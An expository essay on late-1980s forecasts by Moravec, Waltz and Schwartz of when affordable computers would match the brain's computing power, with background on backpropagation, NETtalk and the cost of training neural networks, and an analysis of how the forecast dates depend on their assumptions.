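# 1980s forecasts that faster computers would make neural networks work, and how well they held up

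## Neural networks and computer power in the late 1980s

In the late 1980s a few researchers in computing and robotics tried to predict when a computer would be as powerful as the human brain. They estimated how many operations a second such a machine would need and how fast the price of computation was falling, then calculated when an affordable machine would reach that speed. Their answers usually fell between 2010 and 2030. Neural networks, programs that borrow their basic design from the brain, had just become popular again, and the people who built them were short of computing power. Most of the forecasts were only about hardware, though in hindsight they are easily mistaken for predictions that neural networks would work once computers got fast enough. A computer as fast as the brain may still have no worthwhile programs to run. How much the two claims differ depends on how a neural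 network learns and how much computation the learning takes.

### Units, weights and backpropagation

A neural network consists of many simple units joined by connections, each with a numerical weight that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. Hinton (1989), in *Connectionist Learning Procedures*, described the usual calculation. A unit multiplies each incoming signal by the weight of its connection, adds up the results, and converts the total x into an output between 0 and 1 with the S-shaped function 1/(1 + e^−x). The network's long-term knowledge is stored in its connections and their weights, so training it mostly means changing the weights.

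Units usually sit in layers. The input layer receives the data, the output layer gives the answer, and any layers in between are "hidden". Hidden units give a network most of its power, but for a long time they also made it hard to train. When an output is wrong, comparing it with the right answer shows whether it should be higher or lower. Nobody has specified what a hidden unit's output should be, so it is not obvious how to correct the weights that lead into it.

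Backpropagation solves this. Several people found the method independently, but Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave the demonstrations that caught on. The procedure runs as follows:

1. Feed in an example and compute the outputs of each layer in turn, up to the last.
2. Compare the final outputs with the right answers. The error E is half the sum of the squared differences.
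3. Work backwards. For each output unit, calculate how much E would change if the unit's total input changed slightly. Multiply that by the signal on an incoming connection, and the result is ∂E/∂w, the sensitivity of the error to that connection's weight. For a hidden unit, add up the sensitivities of all the units it feeds, each multiplied by the weight in between, allow for the slope of the hidden unit's own S-curve, and the same calculation carries on one layer down.
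4. Change every weight by −ε × ∂E/∂w, where ε is a small number, so that the error shrinks a little. Then go through the examples again, many times.

Even a small problem could require showing a network the same examples many times. In one toy problem, Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to detect whether a row of six on-off values reads the same in both directions. There are only 64 possible rows, and two hidden units are enough, yet the network needed 1,425 sweeps through the whole set, or about 91,000 presentations.

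### The revival of connectionism

Connectionism was the 1980s name for the research programme that modelled thought with neural networks. It was a minority approach. Hooker (2020) recounts in *The Hardware Lottery* that from the 1960s to the mid-1980s most AI researchers worked on symbolic methods, writing down knowledge and decision rules for a program to apply. Expert systems, programs that applied a specialist's rules, were the practical success of that approach.

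Interest in neural networks grew quickly. The backpropagation article appeared in 1986, as did *Parallel Distributed Processing*, two volumes by a group around the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland that became the movement's manifesto. Seymour Papert of MIT, who had helped to discredit an earlier generation of networks, described his surprise in the 1988 *Daedalus* issue *Artificial Intelligence*. At a planning meeting for that issue in late 1985, he would not have believed that connectionism would soon reach the *New York Times Book Review*. Hinton attributed the new interest partly to hardware, because advances in chip design had made it much easier to build machines with many processors working at once, which suit a network of many units. Supporters of rule-based AI remained unconvinced, for reasons that had little to do with computer speed.

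### NETtalk

The best-known demonstration of the period was NETtalk, a network that learned to pronounce English. Sejnowski and Rosenberg (1987), in *Parallel Networks that Learn to Pronounce English Text*, gave it a window seven letters wide. The text moved through the window one letter at a time, and at each position the network had to output the phoneme, the elementary speech sound, for the middle letter. The other six letters supplied context, which English pronunciation depends on heavily. For example, the "a" in "gave" sounds different from the "a" in "have".

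Each of the seven positions had 29 input units, one for each letter of the alphabet and three for punctuation and word boundaries, making 203 inputs in total. The network also had 80 hidden units, 26 output units and 18,629 weights.

Sejnowski and Rosenberg trained their network on 1,024 words of transcribed speech from a first-grader. At first it produced something like babble, with one vowel sound for all vowels and one consonant for all consonants. After ten passes through the text, a listener could understand it, and after 50 passes it chose the right phoneme 95% of the time. It scored 78% on the next 439 words from the same child, which were not used in training. A version with 120 hidden units learned the 1,000 most common English words and then got 77% of the phonemes right across a dictionary of 20,012 words. Five training passes through the dictionary raised that to 90%.

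These are good results for a program that was given no rules of English pronunciation, but less good for a commercial product. If 90% of phonemes are correct and errors are independent, about four in ten five-phoneme words contain a mistake, although many of NETtalk's mistakes swapped similar sounds and left the speech intelligible. Commercial systems already converted text to speech with hand-written rules and a large look-up table, and Sejnowski and Rosenberg said they were not aiming for perfect performance.

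They also acknowledged choosing seven letters partly because a network of that size took "a few days" to train and their computers could not handle a much larger one. When they did try eleven letters, accuracy on the training words rose from 95% to 97.5%, so more computing power helped, though not by much here.

### What training costs

The computation needed to train a neural network is proportional to the product of the number of weights, the number of examples, and the number of passes through the examples. In *An Implementation of Back-Propagation Learning on GF11, a Large SIMD Parallel Computer*, Witbrock and Zagha (1989) count six arithmetic operations per weight for each example, two going forward and four going backward.

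NETtalk's first experiment made 50 passes through 1,024 words, or about 256,000 examples, assuming five characters per word including the space. At six operations per weight for each example, training the network's 18,629 weights took roughly 29 billion operations. This is a slight overestimate, since the program skipped the correction wherever an output was already close enough. Sejnowski and Rosenberg reported that a network of 10,000 weights processed about two letters a second on a VAX 11/780, a common minicomputer. At the same speed per weight, the experiment would take nearly three days, which agrees with the "few days" they reported.

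A larger network can take less computation to train than a smaller one. In *An Efficient Implementation of the Back-propagation Algorithm on the Connection Machine CM-2*, Zhang, Mckenna and colleagues trained a network of 65,536 weights to clean up noisy pictures of letters. It had more than three times as many weights as NETtalk, but its training took about a third as much computation because it used only 64 pictures, each shown about 400 times.

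Harder tasks increase all three quantities. Witbrock and Zagha described an attempt at Carnegie Mellon University to recognise spoken digits from any speaker. It took around 10,000 passes through a large body of recordings, and a typical run lasted a week on a Convex C-1, a small supercomputer. The two thought a simulator several orders of magnitude faster might permit a serious attempt at recognising ordinary continuous English.

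Hinton estimated that training time on an ordinary serial computer grows roughly as N³, where N is the number of weights, so a network with ten times as many weights takes about a thousand times longer to train. Three quantities each grow roughly in proportion to N: the time for one pass of one example, the number of examples needed, and the number of times the weights must be corrected. Hinton called the estimate very approximate, and the third factor was only an observation that varies with the task. A machine with a separate processor for every connection would reduce the growth to N². He concluded that backpropagation in its existing form was inadequate for large tasks, and he hoped that building networks out of modules would bring big improvements.

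### Measuring computers, and what they cost

The usual measure of a computer's speed in the 1980s was MIPS, millions of instructions per second. An instruction can be almost any basic step, such as fetching a number, comparing two numbers or jumping to another part of the program. Scientists more often counted FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, where one operation is an addition or multiplication of numbers with a fractional part. There is no fixed conversion between the two. The VAX 11/780 had a conventional rating of one MIPS, and the NETtalk timing implies that it delivered about 120,000 useful FLOP/s.

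In 1965 the engineer Gordon Moore predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would keep doubling at a regular pace, which Hooker gives as every two years. Forecasters need a different quantity, price-performance, which is how much computation a fixed sum of money buys. For decades the two rose together, because smaller transistors were also cheaper and faster, and people came to use "Moore's law" for both. But more transistors don't necessarily make a given program faster, and price-performance can rise sharply with little change in the transistor count. In an example from Hooker, a Google team in 2012 used 16,000 conventional processor cores to train a network that could recognise cats. A year later another team managed the same task with two such cores and four GPUs, graphics chips that do many simple calculations at once. One year of Moore's law explains very little of that reduction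 in hardware.

### The formula behind the forecasts

All the forecasts rest on the same piece of arithmetic. If the computing power that a given budget buys doubles every D years, then after t years it has grown by a factor of 2^(t/D). Set that factor equal to the required growth, solve for t, and the result is:

**date = starting year + doubling time × log2(power needed / power available)**

In a hypothetical case, a laboratory in 1988 can afford a machine that does one billion operations a second, but believes its task needs one trillion. Closing that gap, a factor of 1,000, takes about ten doublings in price-performance, since log2(1,000) is almost exactly 10. If price-performance doubles every two years, the laboratory will be able to afford the machine it needs in 20 years, in 2008.

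If the estimate was ten times too low and the task really needs ten trillion, the date moves later by log2(10), or about 3.3, doublings. That is less than seven years, which puts the new date at about 2015. The method is attractive because a forecaster could be wrong by a factor of ten and still name the right decade, and nobody in 1988 knew the brain's computing power even that precisely.

Other errors change the forecast date more. The forecast interval is proportional to the doubling time, so the original date becomes 2003 if the doubling time is 18 months and 2018 if it is three years. The figure for "power available" also depends on how much money the forecaster assumes will be spent on a computer. Zhang and colleagues list the speeds that computers reached on backpropagation networks, and a Cray X-MP supercomputer was 200 times faster than a Sun 3 workstation. With a two-year doubling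 time, a forecast that starts from the workstation gives a date 15 years later than one that starts from the Cray, if all other assumptions are the same.

### Running a network and training it

The "power needed" in these forecasts was nearly always running compute, the operations per second needed to use a finished system. Brain estimates naturally measure this, because they describe what the brain does from moment to moment. Training compute is the total number of operations needed to find the weights. Even for a single example, training takes more operations than running. On a full-sized Connection Machine, a computer with 65,536 simple processors, Zhang and colleagues' program could process 180 million connections a second when only running a network and 40 million when training one.

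For NETtalk, the difference hardly mattered. Running the network takes two operations per weight, or about 37,000 per letter, so reading aloud at 15 letters a second takes a little over half a million FLOP/s. A machine just fast enough to do this could have completed all 29 billion training operations in about 14 hours.

McClelland recalled in Stanford HAI's *From Brain to Machine* (2024) that for some 25 years after 1986, the difficulty was training networks that were deep enough, or training them on enough data. Training compute remains a main limit on modern systems, and a forecast that leaves it out can miss by many years. By Hinton's rule of thumb, a network ten times larger needs ten times as much computation to run and a thousand times as much to train. If computer power doubles every two years, the first increase takes less than seven years and the second about 20.

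## Moravec's forecast, scaled up from the retina

Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, made the best-known of these forecasts in his book *Mind Children* (1988). He calculated that a computer would have to do 10 trillion operations a second to match the human brain. If computers kept improving at the same rate, he predicted, a $10 million supercomputer would reach that speed before 2010, and a $1,000 personal computer by 2030.

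Moravec became interested in the question through robot vision. As a student at Stanford in the 1970s, he was writing a program to steer a vehicle by television camera. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (1978), he complained that the computer took several minutes to process each picture, so it could take hours to find out whether a change to the program had helped. Many of his ideas were impractical to try because they would have slowed the program a further 10 or 100 times. In *Peek at 1998 Moravec book, Preface* (1998), he recalled that John McCarthy, who had founded the Stanford laboratory, thought existing computers lacked only the right programs. Moravec concluded that they were between 100,000 and a million times too slow.

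### What the retina computes

The retina is a thin layer of nerve tissue at the back of the eye that processes images before they reach the rest of the brain. Light-sensitive cells send signals through several kinds of intermediate cell to about a million ganglion cells, whose long fibres form the optic nerve. Each fibre signals differences in brightness across one small patch of the image (an edge) or from one moment to the next (movement). Engineers had already written programs that find edges and movement for robots, so Moravec could work out how fast a computer must be to match the retina.

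He gave the arithmetic in *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998):

1. Each picture requires a million detections of edges or movement, one for each fibre of the optic nerve.
2. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection.
3. The retina processes about ten pictures a second.

Multiplying the three gives a billion (10^9) operations a second, or 1,000 MIPS, the same figure Moravec had used in 1988. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he noted that this was the power of a Cray 2, a leading supercomputer of the time. The retina is less than a centimetre square and half a millimetre thick.

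The method requires only a program that does the same job as a known piece of tissue, not a theory of how neurons compute. Other vision programs suggested the scale was about right. Programs could track a white line at 1 MIPS and follow a road at 100 MIPS. Some could find three-dimensional objects in a cluttered scene in about an hour at 10 MIPS, so Moravec assigned that task 10,000 MIPS, enough to finish in a few seconds.

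The 100 instructions is the least certain of the three numbers, because it depends on how efficient the program is. Moravec had acknowledged this in the 1978 essay, where he made a similar comparison using tightly hand-coded routines. The same routines in interpreted Lisp, the usual language of AI research, would have needed 10 to 100 times as many computers, while special-purpose circuits would have needed far fewer.

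### From the retina to the whole brain

Moravec's 1988 figure for the whole brain, 10^13 operations a second, is 10,000 times his figure for the retina. He explained in *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004) that he had scaled up by the number of neurons. But the neuron counts in his 1998 paper, 100 million for the retina and 100 billion for the brain, give a ratio of only 1,000, or a total of 10^12. In that paper he scaled by volume instead, because neurons in the brain tend to be much larger than those in the retina. The brain has about 100,000 times the retina's volume, which gives a total of 10^14.

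Either way, Moravec had to assume that the rest of the brain computes about as much per neuron, or per cubic centimetre, as the retina does. He had little evidence for this, since the retina was one of the few parts of the nervous system understood well enough to compare with a program. In a later essay, *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind*, he called the step "a risky extrapolation that must serve until something better emerges".

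By 1998 Moravec had one independent check on his estimate, the chess computer Deep Blue, which had beaten the world champion Garry Kasparov the year before. Deep Blue did the work of a general-purpose computer of about 3 million MIPS, one-thirtieth of Moravec's 1998 figure for the brain. He thought Kasparov could plausibly apply about a thirtieth of his brainpower to chess, and if so, the even match supported the estimate. But nobody had measured how much of his brainpower Kasparov used for chess, and a different guess would have supported a different estimate.

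The total is also lower than a simulation of the brain would require. Ten trillion operations a second is only 100 for each of 100 billion neurons, and a single neuron can fire up to 1,000 precisely timed pulses a second. Moravec acknowledged that even his higher 1998 figure was probably too low to simulate real neurons. He meant it for very efficient programs that reproduce what groups of about a thousand neurons do together.

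Moravec put the number of synapses, the connections between neurons, in the brain at 100 trillion. A neural network with one weight per synapse, doing two operations per weight and updating ten times a second, would need 2 × 10^15 operations a second just to run, 200 times the 1988 figure. If price-performance doubles every 18 months, that adds more than 11 years to the date.

### How the estimate became a date

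To estimate when such a machine would be affordable, Moravec plotted the historical fall in the cost of computing and extended the line. He forecast that the price of that much computing power would fall from $10 million in 2010 to $1,000 in 2030. This 10,000-fold drop implies 13.3 doublings of price-performance in 20 years, or one every 18 months.

A calculation from the machines of the time gives a slightly slower pace. By Moravec's later figures, $1,000 bought a 1 MIPS personal computer in 1990. The brain estimate of 10^13 operations a second is 10 million MIPS, so price-performance had to improve 10-million-fold in 40 years, or double about every 21 months.

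In 1991 Moravec wrote that machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, which means it doubled every two years. At that rate, a $1,000 machine matching the brain would arrive in about 2036. The hardware engineer Hal Hardenbergh reviewed Moravec's book in a 1995 magazine column, *Robots Around Us*, and read its trend line in much the same way. By his reading, personal computers would match the brain shortly after 2030, and the price would fall below $1,000 before 2040. Moravec's own date of 2030 assumed a rate closer to that of the 1980s, when he thought the doubling time had shortened to 18 months.

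According to Hardenbergh, Moravec argued that even being wrong by a factor of 100 isn't terribly important when computers improve tenfold every seven years. An error that size moves the date by 14 years. That hardly matters to someone who only wants to know whether the machines will come within a lifetime, but it is most of the gap between Moravec's own two dates.

The hardware projection was not especially controversial. McCarthy, who read the manuscript for the publisher, called the extrapolations of computer power "rather dull, though not inaccurate" in *Review of Moravec's Mind Children* (1986).

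### The power that researchers could afford

Moravec gave separate dates for the supercomputer and the $1,000 machine because he did not expect AI researchers to get the supercomputer. He wrote in 1998 that machines costing tens of millions of dollars go to scientific calculations that cheaper ones can't do, and that it makes no sense to use one to imitate a single person when millions of inexpensive people are available. In his view, AI advances with the computing power that an ordinary research group can afford, so the relevant date was the one for the $1,000 machine.

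Moravec used the same idea to explain why AI had disappointed people for so long. General computer power grew about 100,000-fold between 1960 and 1990, but the power available to a single AI program stayed near 1 MIPS. In *Power and Presence* (1998) he blamed shrinking budgets, because the money available for each machine fell as fast as the price of computing. In the 1970s, AI laboratories could afford machines of about $1 million and worked on PDP-10s. In the early 1980s they bought VAX minicomputers for $100,000, and later in the decade Sun-3 workstations for $10,000. Each of these computers ran at about 1 MIPS. Sejnowski and Rosenberg timed NETtalk on a VAX, so their neural network was subject to the same limit.

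Moravec thought more computing power would let researchers try methods they could previously only speculate about. In 1978 he compared AI with early aviation. Flying is extremely difficult with a weak engine, he argued, but with enough power even a roof shingle will fly, so engineers can build a crude aeroplane first and learn about aerodynamics from using it. In his view, AI researchers on slow machines had to look for shortcuts that might not exist. Faster machines would let them run crude programs and improve them.

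In *Mind Children*, Moravec could point to the long plateau in the computing power available to AI programs, but evidence of what would happen when it ended came only in the 1990s. By 1990 a 1-MIPS computer cost $1,000, and researchers had no reason to buy anything cheaper, so further improvements finally gave their programs more power. Moravec estimated that a single AI program had 30 MIPS available in 1994 and 500 MIPS in 1998.

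The programs did improve. In 1992 Sphinx II, a speech recogniser from Carnegie Mellon, could handle continuous English from any speaker, with a vocabulary of several thousand words. It ran on a 15-MIPS workstation with another 100 MIPS of signal-processing circuits. In October 1995 the experimental vehicle Navlab V crossed the United States and drove itself more than 95% of the time, according to Scientific American's *Rise of the Robots*. Its computer was a 25-MIPS laptop, with a quarter of the power that Moravec's scale assigned to following roads.

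These successes came after faster computers, but other things had changed too. Sphinx II, for example, had learned from hundreds of hours of recordings by thousands of volunteers. Chess is a better comparison. Computer companies lent chess programmers their largest machines from the 1960s onwards, and chess programs improved steadily through the decades in which robotics seemed to stand still. This is good evidence that computing power matters. But chess is an unusually favourable case, because a program that can examine more moves usually plays better even without new ideas, and there was no equally simple way to turn speed into better vision.

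### How the forecast changed

Moravec had been making forecasts of this kind since 1974, and he revised them repeatedly.

| Forecast | Computing power needed | Machine and price | Date | What had changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1974, as recalled in 2004 | 10^12 operations a second | About a million linked microprocessors, a few billion dollars | About 1984 | First estimate, from the number of switching operations in the brain |
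| 1978 essay | About a million PDP-10s | $1 million | About 1988 | He expected a collapse in the price of processors |
| Late 1970s | Not restated | Supercomputer, several million dollars | About 2000 | He gave up hope of a crash programme |
| 1988, *Mind Children* | 10^13 operations a second | $10 million supercomputer; $1,000 personal computer | Before 2010; by 2030 | Retina calculation; ordinary research budgets |
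| 1998 paper and book | 10^14 operations a second | $1,000 personal computer | 2020s for the hardware; about 2038 for humanlike competence | Scaling by brain volume; faster growth in computer power |

The forecast in the 1978 essay was the boldest. Moravec estimated that $1,000 already bought a machine somewhat less powerful than a PDP-10, so a million of them would cost $1 billion. He expected the cost of computing to fall by a factor of 100 in five years, as cheap processors went into cars and household appliances, and by another factor of ten in the five years after that. A million machines would then cost $1 million, or $1 each. This forecast was far off, since by his own later figures a computer of roughly PDP-10 speed still cost $1,000 in 1990. In 1998 he remembered the essay as a call to spend billions of dollars, but the version on his website has the $1 million figure.

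In 1978 Moravec expected a $1 million machine to match the human brain by about 1988. By 1988 he expected a $10 million machine to do so in 2010, which implies a $1 million machine in about 2015 if computing power per dollar doubles every 18 months. That is about 27 years later than his first forecast. His higher estimate of the brain's power accounts for only about five of those years, and most of the rest comes from his much more cautious view of prices.

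Moravec's later summaries of the 1988 forecast don't quite match the book, which gives a price of $1,000 by 2030. The 1998 preface refers to "ten-thousand-dollar personal computers in forty years", which would be about 2028. The 2004 account has the same $10,000 price, with a date of "about 2020 or 2030". The difference is modest. With an 18-month doubling time, a $10,000 machine comes five years before a $1,000 one, so by the book's forecast it would have arrived in about 2025.

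In 1998 Moravec raised his estimate of the computing power needed tenfold but left the hardware date in the 2020s, because computers were by then improving faster. He thought their performance was doubling every year. Going from 500 MIPS in 1998 to 100 million MIPS takes 17.6 doublings, so yearly doubling would have produced the necessary speed by about 2016. If the pace slowed again, to a doubling every 18 months, computers would still reach that speed by about 2024, within his forecast.

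### Where the programs would come from

*Mind Children* covers how anyone would program these computers in much less detail. The blog post *Review Of Mind Children By Hans Moravec* (2025) remarks that the book contains "almost no references to neural networks", and that Moravec discusses no concrete path to human-level AI beyond extending the robotics and symbolic logic of his day. The reviewer finds this odd, because if the programs needn't resemble a brain, it isn't obvious why the brain's computing power should be relevant. But Moravec used the brain to measure how much work the machine had to do, and his conversion rate came from ordinary vision programs, so he didn't need to assume that an intelligent machine would work like a brain internally.

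Moravec expected robotics to repeat the evolution of animals. Researchers would start with machines that could see and move, then add abilities a few at a time. He thought reasoning was the easy part. Computers already played chess at grandmaster level, while robots had trouble finding and moving ordinary chess pieces.

Moravec's plan included some learning. *Mind Children*, as excerpted by biblio-excerptise, describes a robot on an errand that comes to a closed door and knocks forever. Moravec's remedy was a module that detects repetition and produces a weak "pain" signal each time. The signal gradually inhibits the knocking, and the robot moves on. This is learning by punishment and reward, as in animal training, and it doesn't require a neural network.

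In 1991 Moravec arranged these ideas into a schedule. Robots with fixed programs would arrive between 2000 and 2010, and robots that learn from pain and pleasure signals would follow in the next decade. Between 2020 and 2030 robots would begin to rehearse tasks in simulation before attempting them, and by 2040 they would also be able to reason, using programs from conventional AI. Each action a learning robot could take would have a "weight" that rises or falls with experience. Neural networks also have weights, but Moravec's weights rate whole actions that a programmer has already written, such as chopping with the left hand. Machines would gain most human abilities only in the 2030s, after the hardware date of 2030. *Mind Children* had led readers to expect general-purpose robots in homes and factories by 2000, but Moravec admitted in 1998 that there were still no mobile household robots.

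Moravec had a low opinion of neural networks. In *The Universal Robot* he listed them with expert systems and massive parallelism among the "well publicized fads" of the 1980s. He wrote that each produces simple demonstrations and then "bogs down on real problems". In *Thinking Nets* he reviewed a 1994 book whose author thought neural networks would succeed where expert systems had failed. Moravec granted that networks trained on millions of credit card transactions detected fraud better than expert systems did. But he considered neural networks one general-purpose technique among many, often inferior to methods designed for a particular problem, and thought it "highly improbable" that anyone would build fully intelligent machines with them alone.

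He was much more confident about learning in general. He wrote in the same review that people could set every parameter by hand when programs were small, but would have to leave more and more of the work to automatic search and learning as computers and problems grew. By 1998 he could cite text-reading programs as an example. In the late 1980s, these programs ran on 10-MIPS computers and relied on hand-made detectors for the parts of letters. Once computers passed 100 MIPS, programs appeared that could learn unusual typefaces from samples.

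Moravec also saw by then that learning might take far more computing power than running the trained program. He suggested that manufacturers would train robot programs on large computers, perhaps with 1,000 times the power of the one inside the robot, and then copy them into every machine they sold. At the same price per unit of computing power, a robot with a $1,000 computer would need a training computer worth about $1 million. His dates for brain-equivalent hardware applied only to the $1,000 computer.

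## The Connection Machine forecast of 1988 and others like it

Moravec expected little from neural networks, but people developing a computer to run them made a similar forecast. In 1988 the AI researcher David Waltz calculated that a machine with the computing power of the human brain would cost $20 million by 2012, and that enough memory for it would be affordable by 2017. He started from the speed and price of the Connection Machine, a new computer with up to 65,536 small processors. His essay, *The Prospects for Building Truly Intelligent Machines*, appeared in the *Daedalus* issue on artificial intelligence. He took his figures for the brain from another essay in that issue, *The New Connectionism* by the computer scientist Jacob Schwartz.

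### One processor for each unit

Most computers in the 1980s had a single processor that carried out one instruction after another. Danny Hillis, the inventor of the Connection Machine, wanted tens of thousands of processors working at once. Many people thought this could never work well, citing Amdahl's law, which says that the steps a program must do in sequence limit how much extra processors can speed it up. Hillis told Thiel (2016), in *Danny Hillis interview*, that he ignored such proofs because he knew the brain worked. The brain's components are very slow, but it has many of them, and together they recognise patterns that computers of the 1980s could not.

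Hillis believed that neural networks performed poorly because slow computers had kept them tiny. He wanted a machine that could simulate large networks of connected neurons, so he called it the Connection Machine. He also meant it for semantic networks, which store facts as links between concepts.

The Connection Machine broadcasts each instruction to all its processors, which apply it in step to their own data, and a communication network combines the results. As Waltz explained, this suits a neural network well because the machine can give each unit its own processor. A serial computer has to simulate each unit and each link in turn, and go through them all many times to complete one calculation.

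Schwartz also gave a biological argument for parallel machines. The brain recognises what it sees in little more than ten times the reaction time of a single neuron, which leaves no time for a long sequence of steps. He called this a weak clue, though, because a neuron is far more complex than an electronic switch and may do the work of ten or more switching stages in one step.

### Reasoning from memory

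Waltz was at least as interested in another use of the machine. He and his colleague Craig Stanfill had developed "memory-based reasoning", which solves a new problem by finding similar old ones. In their medical example, each processor holds one past patient's symptoms and diagnosis. The machine broadcasts a new patient's symptoms, and every processor computes how closely its record matches them. If the nearest matches are close enough, the program proposes the same diagnosis. The program needs no training beyond the addition of records.

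The difficult part is measuring closeness, because some symptoms predict a diagnosis much better than others. To weigh them, the program has to calculate statistics across all the records, which takes a great deal of computation.

Waltz thought people solve problems more by looking things up than by applying rules. He also doubted that anyone could write enough rules. For example, a rule that birds can fly needs exceptions for penguins, dead birds, and birds with their feet stuck in cement. Neural networks and memory-based programs both learn from examples and can handle cases that don't exactly match any they have seen.

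He didn't claim that either method was close to human intelligence. The medical program didn't use a patient's history and couldn't infer that a drug's dose should depend on body weight. In the near term he favoured hybrids, in which a memory system proposes an answer and a conventional rule-based program checks it. The memory system would use most of the computing power, so his preferred kind of AI depended on cheap parallel hardware, as neural networks did.

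### Schwartz's estimate of the brain

Moravec had asked how fast a computer must be to do the same job as a piece of brain tissue. Schwartz estimated what it would take to imitate the brain neuron by neuron, which is a much larger task:

1. The brain has about 100 billion (10^11) neurons, and a neuron can have as many as 10,000 synapses feeding into it. That makes about 10^15 synapses.
2. Each neuron combines all its inputs about 100 times a second.
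3. This takes roughly 10 million elementary operations per neuron per second, or about ten for each input each time.
4. For 10^11 neurons, the total is 10^18 operations a second.

Schwartz's figure is 100,000 times Moravec's 10^13. Schwartz warned that his estimates could be off by a factor of roughly 100, and that speeds "many orders of magnitude lower" might be enough if someone worked out the logical meaning of the brain's activity. So the two estimates don't contradict each other, because Moravec's was for efficient programs that replace large groups of neurons.

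Schwartz allowed one byte to store the long-term strength of each synapse and four more for its short-term chemical state. He estimated that the brain's long-term memory would take about 10^16 bytes and the short-term data roughly the same. At one byte per synapse, however, his own synapse count gives only 10^15 bytes for long-term memory. The higher figure would be right for a brain with 10^12 neurons, which he had mentioned as a possibility.

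Waltz measured speed in bits per second and didn't show how he converted Schwartz's figures. His results imply that he assumed the brain processes about 7 × 10^19 bits a second and stores 4 × 10^16 bytes. Both numbers fit a brain with 10^12 neurons, if each operation handles eight bits and each synapse needs four bytes. If that is how he got them, he used the top of Schwartz's range for the number of neurons, and his estimate of the necessary speed is about ten times what the usual neuron count would give.

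The choice of what to count matters even more. Schwartz also estimated the brain's internal traffic at 10^13 bits a second, assuming that each neuron outputs about 100 bits a second. By Waltz's figures, a $20 million set of Connection Machines could already process more than that in 1988. But traffic leaves out the work neurons do in combining their inputs, which accounts for nearly all of Schwartz's 10^18 operations.

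### How Waltz arrived at 2012 and 2017

Waltz's calculation for processing speed has four steps:

1. A Connection Machine costs about $4 million and processes 3.6 × 10^12 bits a second, about one twenty-millionth of the brain's rate.
2. An "affordable" machine is one that costs $20 million, the price of the most expensive supercomputer of the day. That buys five Connection Machines, which together process 1.8 × 10^13 bits a second.
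3. Five machines are still too slow by a factor of four million.
4. If computers become a thousand times faster every ten years, closing the gap takes 22 years.

Waltz allowed about 25 years. He seems to have counted from 1987, when he would have been writing, and so arrived at 2012.

Waltz estimated separately that the memory he wanted, 4 × 10^16 bytes, would become affordable in 2017. A Connection Machine could hold up to two gigabytes, which cost about $1 million at the time. At that price, the full amount would have cost $20 trillion, roughly ten times the US national debt. The price of memory had been falling tenfold every five years, so it would take 30 years to fall by the necessary factor of a million. Waltz noted that disks could store the same amount affordably well before then.

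Adding up the speeds of five machines assumes they can divide the work perfectly. They probably couldn't, because signals in a brain-like network would constantly have to pass between machines. This isn't a serious problem for the forecast, because even if four of the five machines contributed nothing, the date would be only 2.3 doublings later.

The speed of 3.6 × 10^12 bits a second is more doubtful, because a processor can handle many bits while doing little useful neural-network calculation. Zhang and colleagues' program, which ran trained networks on a full-sized Connection Machine, processed 180 million connections a second. Schwartz's figures for the brain are 10^15 synapses, each active 100 times a second, or 10^17 connections a second. Measured this way, five machines were too slow by a factor of about 110 million rather than four million, a difference of nearly five doublings.

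### How the date depends on the growth rate

Computing power that improves a thousandfold in ten years doubles every year. Waltz took this rate from the Strategic Computing Initiative, a programme of the US military research agency DARPA that had set it as a goal for the next decade. He thought the goal realistic because the Connection Machine had reached its speed without exotic materials or extreme miniaturisation, which left its designers obvious improvements to make. This is a fair argument for rapid progress in the first ten years, but his forecast required the same pace for more than twenty.

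Another part of his essay implies a slower rate. Waltz argued that the cost of parallel processing should fall as rapidly as the cost of memory, since manufacturers would mass-produce both kinds of chip. He said the cost of memory had fallen tenfold every five years for 35 years, which is equivalent to price-performance doubling every 18 months. At that rate for processors, his forecast date for speed would have been 2021, four years later than his date for memory.

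A factor of four million is about 22 doublings, so each extra six months in the doubling time delays the forecast date by 11 years. The table counts from 1988 and shows this effect together with Schwartz's uncertainty about the brain.

| Time for computing power to double | If the brain needs 100 times less | Waltz's shortfall of four million | If the brain needs 100 times more |
|---|---|---|---|
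| 1 year | 2003 | 2010 | 2017 |
| 18 months | 2011 | 2021 | 2031 |
| 2 years | 2019 | 2032 | 2045 |

Only two of the nine dates fall before 2011, and together they span 42 years. Most of the table is consistent with a machine arriving between 2010 and 2032, but Waltz's date of 2012 requires either the fastest growth rate or a much smaller brain estimate.

Schwartz, writing in the same journal issue as Waltz, was less optimistic about hardware. He thought the largest supercomputers of the following decade would probably not exceed a trillion operations a second, one-millionth of his figure for the brain. At Waltz's rate, a $20 million machine would have reached one four-thousandth of the brain's power by 1998, about 250 times Schwartz's upper estimate. Starting from a trillion operations a second in 1998, a machine would match Schwartz's figure for the brain in about 2018 if speeds doubled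 every year, or in about 2028 if they doubled every 18 months.

Waltz's date is very close to that of Moravec, who expected a $10 million machine to match the brain before 2010. The dates agree because differences between the two calculations happen to cancel out, so neither confirms the other. Waltz set a far higher target, but he also started from a more generous measure of existing hardware and assumed faster growth. His machine of 2012 would process 7 × 10^19 bits a second. Even if each operation used 32 bits, that would be about 2 × 10^18 operations a second, more than 200,000 times the speed of Moravec's supercomputer.

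Moravec's main date was for a $1,000 machine. Waltz's $20 million machine would need another 14 doublings to fall to that price, so even at his rate of one doubling a year, it would not do so until about 2026.

### What would take longer than the hardware

Waltz called it "certain" that hardware to match the brain would be affordable within about thirty years. He was much less sure about the other work needed, and wrote that building the hardware might be the easiest part. Researchers would still have to work out how the mind is organised, collect the knowledge that people are born with or learn, and write the software. He expected this work to take until "well beyond 2017".

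One of his reasons was the difficulty of learning from delayed results. Waltz thought that when a reward or punishment comes at once, it is reasonably tractable to work out which connections to change, because the units responsible are still active. When it comes much later, the network has to store its earlier states and determine which of them led to the result. Researchers had made promising progress on this problem but had not solved it.

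Waltz also doubted that a large network with random connections could organise itself into a mind, however long it trained. Newborn foals can walk and avoid obstacles within minutes, and two-month-old babies show surprise when one object seems to pass through another. Since babies that young can't have learned this by touch, he concluded that much of the brain's organisation is present at birth. He expected that engineers would have to supply similar organisation, and thought learning would be suitable only for producing individual modules of an intelligent system.

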